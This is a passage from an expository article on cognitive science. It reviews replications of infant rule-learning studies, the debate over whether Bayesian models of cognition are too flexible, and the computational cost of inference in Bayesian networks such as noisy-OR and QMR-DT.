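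The question is hard to settle partly because a network's success can depend on what it learned earlier. A network that has practised on many other syllables, judging whether each one repeats the one before, can represent both "la ta ta" and "wo fe fe" as "new, new, repeat" and will easily extend the pattern. Defenders of the network can say that seven-month-olds have had plenty of similar experience, but critics can answer that the practice taught the network the relation "same as", which is what needed explaining.

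Frank and Tenenbaum offered a Bayesian explanation in 2011. In their model, infants consider a set of possible rules and apply the size principle, so they favour the narrowest rule that fits what they have heard. The model also seemed to explain a puzzling result from Gerken (2006), who played nine-month-olds only four different sentences. Some infants heard AAB sentences with four different endings, such as "le le di" and "wi wi je", and later distinguished AAB from ABA in new syllables. Others heard AAB sentences that all ended in "di", such as "le le di" and "wi wi di", and distinguished the two patterns only when the new sentences also contained "di".

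Suppose the language has eight syllables and the infant considers four rules, all equally probable at first. The rule "the first two match" allows 8 × 8 = 64 sentences, because any syllable can be doubled and any can come last. If the last syllable must also be "di", only 8 sentences are left. Each of those 8 is therefore eight times as probable under the narrower rule, and hearing four of them favours that rule by 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1.

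| Rule | Sentences allowed | Probability after four sentences ending in "di" | Probability after four sentences with different endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three syllables | 512 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| The last is "di" | 64 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| The first two match | 64 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| The first two match and the last is "di" | 8 | 0.9995 | 0 |

An infant who has learned the narrowest rule has no reason to look longer at "ba ba po" than at "ba po ba", since both break the rule by not ending in "di", but an infant who heard varied endings will find only "ba po ba" wrong.

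In 2010 Gerken found that infants trained on "di" sentences did generalise the repetition if they heard three sentences with other endings near the end of training. The model predicts this too, because one sentence without "di" reduces the probability of both "di" rules to zero.

### Narrow rules or noticeable ones

Endress (2013) argued in *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction* that people learn the rules that stand out to them, whether or not those rules are narrow. In this account, people have a built-in detector for repeated items and, separately, tend to remember what comes first and last in a sequence. Gerken's infants would have noticed both the repetition and the final "di", and treated any sentence that broke either pattern as odd. The three extra sentences would have got them used to hearing sentences without "di".

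Endress also thought it absurd that, after 10,000 sentences ending in "di", a single sentence with another ending would make the model abandon the "di" rule completely. That is true of the simplest version of the model, but Frank and Tenenbaum also built versions that allow for memory errors.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose the learner assumes that she mishears one sentence in ten, and that a misheard sentence is equally likely to be any of the 512. Each sentence without "di" then favours "the first two match" over the narrowest rule by about 73 to 1, while each sentence with "di" favours the narrowest rule by about 7.9 to 1. One sentence without "di" would therefore outweigh two with it, but not 10,000, and three would outweigh six but not seven. The model would predict Gerken's 2010 result if infants counted each of the four "di" sentences once, but not if they counted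 every repetition.

To test whether people prefer narrow rules, Endress played 14 adults 16 speech sentences, all AAB or all ABB. They then chose which of two new sequences was more like what they had heard. One was made of rhesus monkey calls in the right pattern, and the other of human syllables in the wrong pattern. Ten of the 14 preferred the syllables, and on average people chose the right pattern 24 per cent of the time. Another 14 adults chose between right and wrong patterns when both were made of monkey calls. They picked the right one 75 per cent of the time, so people could hear the pattern in the calls.

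Endress reasoned that a learner who prefers narrow rules should have chosen the monkey calls, because "the last two match" is a much narrower rule than "all the sounds are syllables". But the narrowest rule that fits the training is "syllables whose last two match", and both test sequences break it. The Bayesian explanation of Gerken's results relies on the same kind of combined rule. The size principle doesn't determine which violation a learner with this rule should consider worse.

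Frank (2013), in *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*, replied that the experiment showed only that people's choices depend on more than narrowness. Monkey calls are startling in what seems to be a language task, so it is unsurprising that people rejected them. He thought a theory of rule learning needed both narrowness and salience (how much a rule stands out), and that a probabilistic model could combine them. He cited studies of word learning and the squeaky-ball experiments as independent evidence that learners prefer narrow hypotheses.

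Frank also argued that Endress assumed what needed explaining. Endress proposed that infants expect new sentences to fit all the patterns they have picked up, but did not specify which patterns they can pick up. Gerken's varied sentences also fit the rule "ends in di, je, li or we". Predicting that infants ignore this rule requires a list of the rules they can consider, which the Bayesian model provides.

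They also disagreed about whether infants could do the calculation. In one experiment that Frank and Tenenbaum modelled, infants heard syllables and saw shapes at the same time, which allows 262,144 sequences. Endress worked out that infants would have to check about 900 a second to get through them all. Frank answered that infants and adults can estimate the size of a set without counting its members. A year later, in *How are Bayesian models really used?* (2014), Endress accepted that Bayesian models could be rigorous versions of psychological theories, but argued that researchers seldom use them that way.

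A later study gave clearer evidence for salience. In *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* (2016), Gervain and Endress played 40 adults six-syllable sentences that had "di" at one end and a doubled syllable at the other. Each regularity allows the same number of sentences, so the size principle doesn't predict that either will be learned more readily. The participants accepted new sentences that kept both regularities and rejected those that broke both, but did no better than chance when a sentence broke only one. In a second experiment, the test sentences had either "di" or the doubled syllable in the wrong place. When the training sentences had ended in "di", people tended to reject sentences with a misplaced "di" but accept those with a misplaced repetition.

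The "di" rule was therefore easier to learn than the repetition rule, and the number of sentences each rule allows cannot explain why. A Bayesian model could give the "di" rule a higher prior, but the modeller would then be choosing that prior based on the experiment's results. But both of Endress's experiments tested adults, and different rules may stand out to babies.

### Earlier doubts

Researchers ran dozens of variations on the 1999 experiments, using tones, shapes, gestures and pictures of animals. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (2018), Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams combined 20 reports from 11 laboratories, covering 63 experiments and 1,318 infants. On average, infants favoured the unfamiliar pattern, with an effect size of 0.25. They learned best from material that meant something to them, such as speech, faces or pictures of dogs, where the effect was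 around 0.4. If the published studies are representative, these effects are real, but they are much smaller than those of 1999.

The results also varied greatly. Infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern in some experiments and the familiar one in others. One study found that younger infants learned a pattern from music that older infants did not. Another found that five-month-olds failed to learn from speech alone. Rabagliati and colleagues warned that infant studies are usually small and that researchers must often make subjective decisions, such as whether to exclude a fussy baby. They also warned that journals had more reason to publish positive results than failures.

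Gerken had already mentioned, in a footnote to the 2006 paper, that a pilot study with seven-month-olds had not reproduced the 1999 result. Geambașu had twice failed to reproduce it in the Netherlands. The Dutch infants preferred sentences with a doubled syllable, whichever pattern they had trained on.

### The two large replications

Geambașu and colleagues then tried to repeat the second of the 1999 experiments as exactly as possible. They obtained the original recordings and used the same patterns, procedure and age group, but tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories instead of 16 in one. On average, the infants looked for 6.52 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 6.60 seconds when it was not. They looked slightly longer at the unfamiliar pattern in two laboratories and at the familiar one in the other two. The Bayes factor was 3.08 in favour of no effect, which counts as moderate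 evidence.

The study had flaws. One laboratory presented the test sentences in a fixed order, and equipment at another failed to record the last three trials for ten infants. More importantly, the recordings contained English sounds, which most of the infants had probably rarely heard. Two minutes may have been too short for them to get used to the sounds and notice the pattern.

ManyBabies 3 addressed this by using new recordings. Thirty laboratories in 16 countries tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, who had 33 main languages among them. Visser and colleagues analysed 650, excluding the rest for reasons such as equipment errors, fussiness or too few usable trials. They chose syllables that babies with many language backgrounds should be able to tell apart, recorded them from a natural voice, and made them equal in length, pitch and loudness. Some laboratories used the head-turn procedure,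 while others showed a single screen and recorded how long infants looked at it. The researchers settled their methods and analysis in advance, and wrote the analysis program with the condition labels scrambled so that they could not see the result.

Before starting, the researchers simulated the study 1,000 times with 400 infants. The simulated study detected an effect of 0.1, less than half the average in the earlier literature, in 93 per cent of runs.

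The study found no evidence that infants learned the rules. They looked for about the same time at both kinds of sentence, and the data were compatible with a difference of no more than about 3 per cent in either direction, compared with 40 per cent in 1999. Only one of the 31 samples, which had usable data from 15 infants, showed a significant effect, and one or two would be expected by chance. Infants' age, the number of languages they heard, the method and the type of pattern made no detectable difference. There was also no sign of learning in 31 infants who accidentally heard the training sentences for four minutes instead of two, or in an analysis of only the first four trials.

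The Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect is less decisive than it sounds, because Visser and colleagues compared "no effect" with a hypothesis that gave equal prior weight to effects of any size, even very large ones. Such a broad hypothesis gives little probability to any particular result, just as a broad concept does under the size principle. A hypothesis that predicted a small effect would have done better. The narrow range of plausible differences is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the choice of alternative hypothesis.

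The infants' average looking time fell from about 7.5 seconds to 5.1 over the 12 trials, so the measure was sensitive enough to detect boredom. An earlier ManyBabies project had found the effect it tested for, that babies prefer speech addressed to babies. Large studies of this kind can therefore detect robust effects.

### Could the infants have learned anyway?

Visser and colleagues accept that some unidentified feature of their recordings or design may have prevented infants from showing what they could do. Their syllables, unlike the original ones, did not vary in length and intonation. However, other experiments with equally controlled syllables had reported rule learning. A rule about A and B should apply to any syllables that infants can tell apart, so if infants learn abstract rules, it is particularly hard to explain why a change of recording should matter.

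Only 19 of the infants closely matched those in the original study, meaning that they were seven months old, heard mainly English and were tested with the head-turn procedure. They showed no sign of learning (p = 0.51). Nineteen is three more than Marcus and colleagues tested in each experiment, but it is still too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Neither replication tested mainly English-learning infants with the original recordings, because the Dutch study used those recordings with infants who were mostly not learning English, and ManyBabies 3 tested many infants learning English but used different recordings.

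Some infants may also have preferred the familiar pattern and others the unfamiliar one, so that the average was zero. The results varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce (p = 0.56), so opposite preferences probably did not cancel out across laboratories, but they could have done so within each one. Babies today may also differ from those of the 1990s in what holds their attention. These possibilities are reasons to be cautious about concluding that infants cannot learn rules. They do not support the original claim that seven-month-olds readily learn them after two minutes, because that claim rested on a large and nearly universal preference for the unfamiliar pattern.

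### What the result costs each account

The replications remove the algebraic account's best-known evidence from infants. This weakens the argument that infants can apply rules to new items before they know any grammar, an ability that might help them learn it. The replications do not affect Marcus's evidence from adults, such as how adults handle new verbs.

The result weakens the evidence both for and against neural networks as models of infants. The networks built to match the 1999 data reproduced an effect that may not exist under most conditions. Critics of networks mainly used those data to show that infants can do something that simple recurrent networks cannot. If infants don't reliably extend ABB to new syllables after two minutes, a network that fails to do so is no longer a poor model of them, at least on this task. Likewise, the success of the structural alignment program of Kuehne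 and colleagues now shows that comparison could produce such learning, but not that it explains what infants do.

The Bayesian account is in one respect the most open to refutation, because it specifies what a learner ought to conclude. The eight syllables of the original training can form 512 three-syllable sentences, of which 56 fit ABB with two different syllables. Sixteen examples therefore favour ABB over "any three syllables" by more than a thousand trillion to one. A learner who considered both rules and remembered the sentences would be practically certain of the pattern, and would be surprised by "ba po ba".

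The account could still be right if infants do not consider such rules, forget most of what they hear, or learn the pattern without showing it in their looking times. Frank and Tenenbaum presented their models as a baseline from which people's behaviour might depart, and each of these would be a departure. But the model allows all three and does not identify which is right. Its setting for memory errors adds to the problem, because the model can explain success by assuming good memory and failure by assuming bad memory. Frank defended the setting on the reasonable ground that nobody has a complete theory of how memory for spoken syllables differs from memory for, say, photographs of dogs. Still, neither result gives the model much support until someone measures infants' memory separately.

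The evidence for the size principle in rule learning is also weaker. It came largely from Gerken's experiments, which were small variations on the 1999 design. According to Endress, the difference between infants who heard only "di" and those who heard varied endings was not statistically significant. The evidence for the principle from squeaky balls and word learning does not depend on these studies.

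### Other evidence of abstraction in infants

Researchers have also tested infants with methods other than the 1999 procedure. In 2008, Gervain and colleagues measured newborns' brain activity and found that it differed between ABB and ABC sequences but not between ABA and ABC. This suggests that babies are born sensitive to immediate repetition, which Endress's repetition detector would explain without variables. In an experiment with shapes, eight-month-olds likewise learned ABB but not AAB or ABA. A learner with a general ability to bind items to variables should not find ABA so much harder than ABB.

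The experiments in which three-month-olds seemed to recognise pairs of toys as "same" or "different" are further evidence of abstraction. But they too were small and sensitive to details of the method, so their findings need the same large-scale testing.

Infants may also be able to learn rules from meaningful pictures, such as dogs and cats, although the replications make the published average for such material less convincing. Speech was among the materials that worked best in the analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, yet ManyBabies 3 used speech and found no effect. Averages of published studies tend to be larger than the results of multi-laboratory studies planned in advance.

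Looking times may also be the wrong measure. Two offshoots of ManyBabies 3 are exploring whether rule learning can be detected in infants' pupil size or brain activity, which might respond to a broken pattern even when a baby doesn't look at the light for longer.

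## Whether a Bayesian fit explains learning

Frank and Tenenbaum's model of infant rule learning can match infants' successes by assuming good memory and their failures by assuming bad memory. Critics see the same weakness across Bayesian psychology. A modeller chooses the hypotheses, the priors, the likelihoods and the decision rule that turns the learner's probabilities into an answer. If the modeller can adjust these choices until the model matches people's behaviour, the match is poor evidence about how people learn. Frank, in his exchange with Endress, said the complaint arises because modellers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently.

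An invented example shows how much a prediction can depend on the prior. Anna and Ben want to predict whether a child who has heard "fep" applied to three Dalmatians will accept a poodle as a fep. Both consider only two meanings, "dog" and "Dalmatian", and treat the category of dogs as four times as large, so each Dalmatian multiplies the odds in favor of "Dalmatian" by 4. They disagree only about the prior. Anna thinks "dog" starts out four times as probable as "Dalmatian". Ben thinks children prefer names for middle-sized categories so strongly that "dog" starts out 1,000 times as probable.

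| Dalmatians called "fep" | Probability that a poodle is a fep, with Anna's prior | The same, with Ben's prior |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| one | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| three | 0.06 | 0.94 |

After three Dalmatians, Anna expects the child to reject the poodle and Ben expects the child to accept it. Whatever the child does, one of them can report a good fit. Any result in between would match some prior between theirs. If 40 per cent of children accepted the poodle, a prior of about 43 to 1 would fit.

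Testing a second group of children would remove this freedom. Suppose half the children who see one Dalmatian accept the poodle. The prior must then be 4 to 1, so the model predicts that only about 6 per cent of children who see three Dalmatians will accept it, and a result of 40 per cent would show that the model is wrong.

### Just-so stories

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected to research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compared it to behaviourism, which explained behaviour without reference to mental processes, and to evolutionary psychology. They wanted Bayesian models to take account of psychological and neural mechanisms, and complained that researchers seldom compare several Bayesian models of the same task. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that nobody holds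 this extreme view and that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and compare models.

Bowers and Davis (2012) made the charge in more detail in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, which could have explained any other feature just as well. One of their cases is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast, as in fog. Weiss and colleagues explained it with a prior that favours slow movement, because a Bayesian observer relies more on the prior when the view is poor, but they admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects often seem faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that a prior rising at high speeds would fit such a result.

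Modellers can also change the goals they assume people have. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they usually dive early. Bar-Eli and colleagues argued that diving early is rational if goalkeepers also want to avoid conceding a goal without having dived, which feels worse. Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable, but point out that researchers would also have called goalkeepers optimal if they had waited.

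Bowers and Davis's other main complaint is that Bayesian modellers seldom test simpler theories. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students questions such as how long a man who is now 39, or 83, will live. The answers were close to those of a Bayesian model that used real life spans as its prior, and they concluded that people do not rely on shortcuts that ignore priors. Mozer and colleagues then fitted the data equally well with a model that based each guess on just two memories. In later experiments by Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model. Bowers and Davis still wanted a comparison with more plausible rivals. For example, people might know that life expectancy is about 75 and add a few years for anyone older.

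### A description of the problem

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bayesian modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. Their models work at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem a mind solves. The best solution depends on what the learner assumes, so every Bayesian model is a hypothesis about the problem, including those assumptions. On this view, Anna and Ben have different theories about what children expect words to mean, and further experiments can test both.

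Griffiths and colleagues also distinguished a model from a framework. Experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model, but not the Bayesian approach as a whole, just as no single result could refute the germ theory of disease. Scientists judge a framework by whether it keeps producing new predictions that experiments confirm, or whether they must keep revising it to fit the results.

One productive idea is the prediction that information passed along a chain of people will drift towards their shared priors, whatever the information is about. Researchers tested this prediction with people, and it gave them a way to estimate priors, the chain of guesses that Cui and Yu later used with language models.

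Griffiths and colleagues added that other approaches leave the modeller as many choices. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its structure, learning algorithm, starting weights and training data. Bayesian assumptions may look more arbitrary only because the modeller has to state them.

Bowers and Davis had anticipated this defence. They agreed that many other models are too flexible, but noted that Bayesians had advertised theirs as more constrained. They also argued that a model of the problem has fewer chances to fail, because it makes no predictions about matters such as reaction times or the effects of brain damage. In a further response, Bowers and Davis (2012) said that in practice researchers still treat a good fit as evidence that people are nearly optimal.

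Griffiths and colleagues are right that one bad model does not refute a framework. But if we judge the framework by its record, that record has to include the tasks on which its models fail.

### Other tasks, other assumptions

Gary Marcus, who ran the 1999 infant experiments, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013) that the published record is too favourable to such models. They began with a model by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum that closely predicted people's judgements of whether a tower of blocks would fall. It assumes that people apply Newton's physics correctly but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied the model to a balance beam with weights on each side. It nearly always gave the right answer, but children and many adults get such problems wrong, for instance by counting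 the weights and ignoring their distance from the middle.

Marcus and Davis also changed the assumptions behind successful models. In another question from the 2006 study, a friend quotes her favourite line of a poem and gives its line number, and the participant guesses the poem's length. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their prior from the lengths of poems in an online collection, and assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. Marcus and Davis examined a collection of readers' favourite passages and found that most come from the beginning or the end. *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"* gives how many lines people and each model expected to follow the quoted one.

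| Favourite line | People's average guess | Model with favourites spread evenly | Model based on real favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5th | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12th | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32nd | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67th | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The original model misses people's guesses by 3.6 lines on average, and the new model, with its more realistic assumption, misses by 8.6. People may wrongly believe that favourite lines are spread evenly. If so, the original model could describe their reasoning correctly, but that reasoning would not be optimal. Or they may do no such calculation. The fit cannot distinguish these possibilities without a separate measure of what people believe about favourite lines. However, the new model's predictions for later lines rest on only 50 passages.

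The other case concerns the decision rule. In a 2012 experiment by Frank and Goodman, people saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. They were told that a speaker had used the word "blue" for one of the objects, and they divided $100 in bets among the three. In the model, speakers choose words in proportion to how specific the words are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the circle says "blue" a third of the time. "Square" also fits two objects, so a speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time.

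Other participants had judged the probability of being the topic to be 0.4 for the circle and 0.2 for the blue square. Multiplying these by the likelihoods gives 0.133 for the circle and 0.1 for the blue square, so the model predicts that bets will split 57 to 43. People's bets were very similar.

Marcus and Davis point out that a speaker who always chose the most specific word would never call the circle "blue", so listeners who expected this would bet everything on the blue square. Even if the rule stays the same, letting the speaker also say "round" changes the split to 45 for the circle and 55 for the square.

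The squeaky-ball model is just as sensitive to its assumptions. It gives a probability of 0.37 that all the balls squeak when the box holds mostly blue balls and 0.03 when it holds mostly yellow ones. Marcus and Davis added the possibility that the experimenter was picking blue balls for their colour, which she could see, unlike their squeakiness. The probabilities became 0.43 and 0.34, a much smaller gap than the one between the 80 and 33 per cent of infants who squeezed the yellow ball.

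### The answer and the rejoinder

Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the models in a short reply, *Relevant and Robust*. Frank (2014) defended the word experiment more fully in *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*. The model had no numerical settings fitted to the data, and he and his colleagues had already used the same decision rule in 2009, with an earlier model and separate data. His group and at least one other had repeated the experiment with very similar results. He concluded that the real complaint was that they had tested the model on only one task, which is a reason to test it on more.

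In their rejoinder, *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded that Goodman and colleagues had used the rule consistently in their work on communication. But Bayesian models of other tasks use other rules. Some always choose the most probable answer, some choose answers in proportion to their probability, and some take the median. Marcus and Davis saw no principle for deciding which rule applies where. Goodman and colleagues had written that "an optimal analysis is not *the* optimal analysis", which Marcus and Davis thought avoided the problem.

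Frank's evidence is a good answer to the suspicion that he chose the rule to fit the results, but it does not show why people should follow that rule, which matters for any claim that they are rational. Someone who thinks the circle is more likely would maximise her expected winnings by betting all $100 on it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people may instead draw one guess at random from their posterior, which is sensible if the effort of further thought outweighs the harm of a mistake. In a passage in *bayes and marr and conceptual motivation* (2015), the philosophers Eberhardt and Danks object to relaxing the standard of rationality in this way, because models other than the Bayesian one then meet it too.

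Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, propose that researchers can use Bayesian models to state psychological theories precisely without claiming that people are optimal. In their three case studies, dropping the optimality claim led to different models than keeping it. A descriptive model avoids the argument about rationality, but it needs the same evidence as any other theory.

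### What would make a fit informative

The strongest safeguard is to measure or control the prior separately. Griffiths and colleagues controlled it in the "super lead" experiment by choosing how common super pencils were. Experimenters can seldom control what a child already believes about words, but they can estimate it from other children or other tasks. The chain of guesses is one way to estimate a prior, although it assumes that people answer by drawing from a Bayesian posterior. Researchers who use it should start the chain from several points, as Cui and Yu did, to check that the results converge.

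Researchers can also register their hypotheses, priors, likelihoods and decision rule before collecting data, along with the result that would count against the model. This prevents them from choosing assumptions to fit the data, though the assumptions may still be false.

Researchers should then compare the model with non-Bayesian models that have a similar number of free choices. Lu and colleagues made such a comparison in a 2008 study of how people judge the strength of causes. They combined two likelihoods with two priors to make four Bayesian models. The best of these had at most one adjustable setting and accounted for up to 92 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, at least as much as the best non-Bayesian model, which had four adjustable settings. But counting adjustable settings is not enough, because the list of possible words or the set of hypotheses is also a choice.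 The word model had no fitted numbers, yet adding "round" to its list changed its prediction.

Model comparisons may still give different results. *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* describes two large comparisons of models of how confident people are in what they see. One favoured a rule of thumb overall, although each type of model fitted at least one person. The other favoured a model with a particular kind of random error. Experiments designed to make the models' predictions differ as much as possible could help resolve such disagreements.

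### The same standard for structural models

Structural models also depend on their makers' choices, mostly about how to describe the input. Without its marks for matching syllables, the program by Kuehne and colleagues would have had almost no way to tell ABA from ABB. The simulation by Chen and colleagues likewise relied on their choice to require three showings of each pair of toys.

In *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, Alhama and Zuidema make a similar criticism of both camps. They argue that once a model assumes rules and variables, the infants' task is so simple that the results are hardly surprising. They also note that Frank and Tenenbaum adapted their list of possible rules to each experiment.

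Separate evidence about what infants notice could limit these choices. For example, the newborns in Gervain's study seemed to detect only immediate repetitions. If this is also true of seven-month-olds, a program that models them should mark only matches between neighbouring syllables. It would then predict that infants trained on ABA cannot tell new ABA sentences from sentences with three different syllables. The program by Kuehne and colleagues marks every match, so it predicts that they can.

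## Whether Bayesian models scale to many classes and causes

Bayesian models of children's learning mostly deal with small problems, such as two blocks on a machine or a few dozen photographs, but children go on to learn thousands of words and to reason about events with many possible causes. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller, 2019) argues that Bayesian models become intractable on realistic data, and that models built on shortcuts have scaled better, for example in robots. This objection could refer to the difficulty of storing a model's probabilities, calculating an answer from them, or finding the right model. For a given model, one of these can be easy while another is infeasible.

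### Storing the probabilities

Suppose a learner sorts animals into 1,000 classes by 50 yes-or-no features, such as having feathers. The simplest Bayesian network for this has one variable for the class and an arrow from it to each feature. It needs the probability of every feature in every class, which makes 50,000 numbers, plus 999 for the class priors. Doubling the number of classes roughly doubles this total, so storage is no obstacle. The network needs so few numbers because it treats the features as independent within each class, so knowing that a dog is heavy would reveal nothing about whether it has long legs.

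Tables grow much faster when one variable has many parents. If a fever has 20 possible causes, each present or absent, its table needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, one for each combination, and each additional cause doubles that number. A computer can store a million numbers, but a learner has to estimate them from experience, and most of the combinations will never occur in the patients it sees. Díez and Druzdzel (2006), in *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering*, call obtaining the numbers the hardest task in building Bayesian networks.

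The usual remedy is a rule called noisy-OR. Each cause that is present has its own probability, *q*, of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if all of them fail. One extra number, the leak, covers causes that are not on the list. Then

P(no effect) = (1 − leak) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. Twenty causes need 21 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

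The burglar alarm nearly follows this rule. It stays silent 6 per cent of the time when there is only a burglary and 71 per cent of the time when there is only an earthquake. If the two act independently, it should stay silent about 4.3 per cent of the time when both happen, and so ring 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent in its table. The activation law for blickets is also a noisy-OR, in which blickets never fail and there is no leak.

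Noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone and that no cause interferes with another. It cannot represent a drug that prevents a fever, or two chemicals that explode only when mixed. Díez and Druzdzel review similar rules for other cases, such as effects that need all their causes at once.

Large networks can therefore be compact when most variables have few parents or follow a simple rule. Drużdżel's slides *"Canonical" Models* describe a practical network with 2,127 variables and 12,351 stored numbers. A single table covering every combination of its variables' values would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries.

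### Calculating an answer

Calculating a probability from a compact model can still take a very long time. *The Hidden Elegance of Causal Interaction Models* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2019) points out that most calculation methods expand a noisy-OR rule back into its full table. The calculation must also sum over the possible values of every unobserved variable. For example, to find the probability of a burglary after two phone calls, we sum over whether there was an earthquake and whether the alarm rang. With 40 unobserved yes-or-no variables, a straightforward sum would have about a trillion terms.

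Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

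Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag's *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* shows how to turn puzzles of this kind into networks. For the map, each country becomes a variable with three equally probable colours. Each border becomes a variable that is certain to be "yes" if the two countries' colours differ and "no" if they match. A chain of further variables checks that every border is a "yes". The probability that the check succeeds is above zero only if three colours are enough. A method that always calculated this probability quickly could therefore solve every colouring puzzle quickly.

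Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, this applies whether the answer has to be within a fixed margin of the true probability or within a fixed percentage of it. In the map example, an estimate within 10 per cent of zero must itself be zero, so even a rough answer of this kind would reveal whether the map has a solution. Methods that use random numbers and are only probably right also fail, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

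These worst-case results show that no method is quick for every network, but many networks are easy. Much depends on how densely the arrows connect the variables, which computer scientists measure by treewidth. Treewidth is roughly one less than the size of the largest group of variables that a calculation has to consider together. In the alarm network, that group is burglary, earthquake and alarm, so the treewidth is 2. A chain of 1,000 variables has a treewidth of only 1. Its variables have at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of values, but a program can work along the chain one link at a time.

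The time for exact inference grows exponentially with the treewidth, but only linearly with the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag also proved that no general method can be fast on networks with large treewidth, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggests that the memory needed for exact inference also grows exponentially with the treewidth.

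The probabilities in the tables matter too. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a quick approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. For each value of a variable, they took the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability its table gives that value. For the alarm ringing, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.001, or 950. For a border on the map it is 1 to 0, which is infinite, so the method does not apply. Huggins concludes that nearly deterministic variables cause the difficulty. This is a problem for attempts to combine probability with strict rules, which give probabilities of 0 and 1.

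### Six hundred diseases

The medical network QMR-DT uses noisy-OR to link about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A patient can have several diseases at once, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible diagnoses. Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999), tested the network on 48 difficult cases. General methods of exact inference were infeasible because the largest group of variables they had to consider together typically contained about 150.

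Negative findings are easy to handle. Under noisy-OR, the probability that a patient does not have a symptom is a product with one factor for each disease, so the evidence changes the probability of each disease separately. Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, prove a similar result for networks built entirely from "or" rules, however densely connected the networks are.

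Positive findings are much harder, because the probability of having a symptom is 1 minus such a product. Three symptoms give an expression like (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), which has eight terms when multiplied out, and each additional symptom doubles that number. An exact method designed for this network could handle about 20 positive findings. The difficult cases had a median of 36 and a maximum of 61, and Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that the method would take an average of 50 years on each. Even a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more findings in the same time.

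Jaakkola and Jordan instead replaced some of the awkward terms with simpler ones that let the diseases separate again. On the four cases with few enough positive findings to compute exact answers, the exact method took 27 seconds on average and the approximation 0.11 seconds. The 20 diseases that the exact method ranked most probable were all among the first 23 on the approximate list.

The other 44 cases had no exact answers to compare with. Jaakkola and Jordan ran a random sampling method twice, with 400,000 samples each time, and the two runs often disagreed. Both runs fell roughly within the approximation's mathematical limits in only 24 of the 48 cases. For those 24, the approximation ranked the diseases reasonably well, in about 0.3 seconds per case. Approximate diagnosis among hundreds of diseases therefore worked in the cases that could be checked, but these were only half of the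 total.

Later work has aimed at larger networks. *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) describes a network that more than 50 doctors were helping to build and that was planned to cover about 40,000 diseases and health conditions. In *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023), Dedieu, Zhou and colleagues use a method in which variables repeatedly exchange numerical messages with their neighbours. They rewrote the noisy-OR rule so that the computation for each message grows in proportion to the number of causes instead of doubling with each added cause. Their method learned from large datasets and was up to 100 times faster than an earlier approach on some problems.

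### Finding the right network

Experts supplied the arrows in QMR-DT, but a child has to work out what causes what. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 29,281 possible networks on five variables, including the alarm network, and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A computer that checked a billion networks every second would need more than 130 years to check all those on ten variables.

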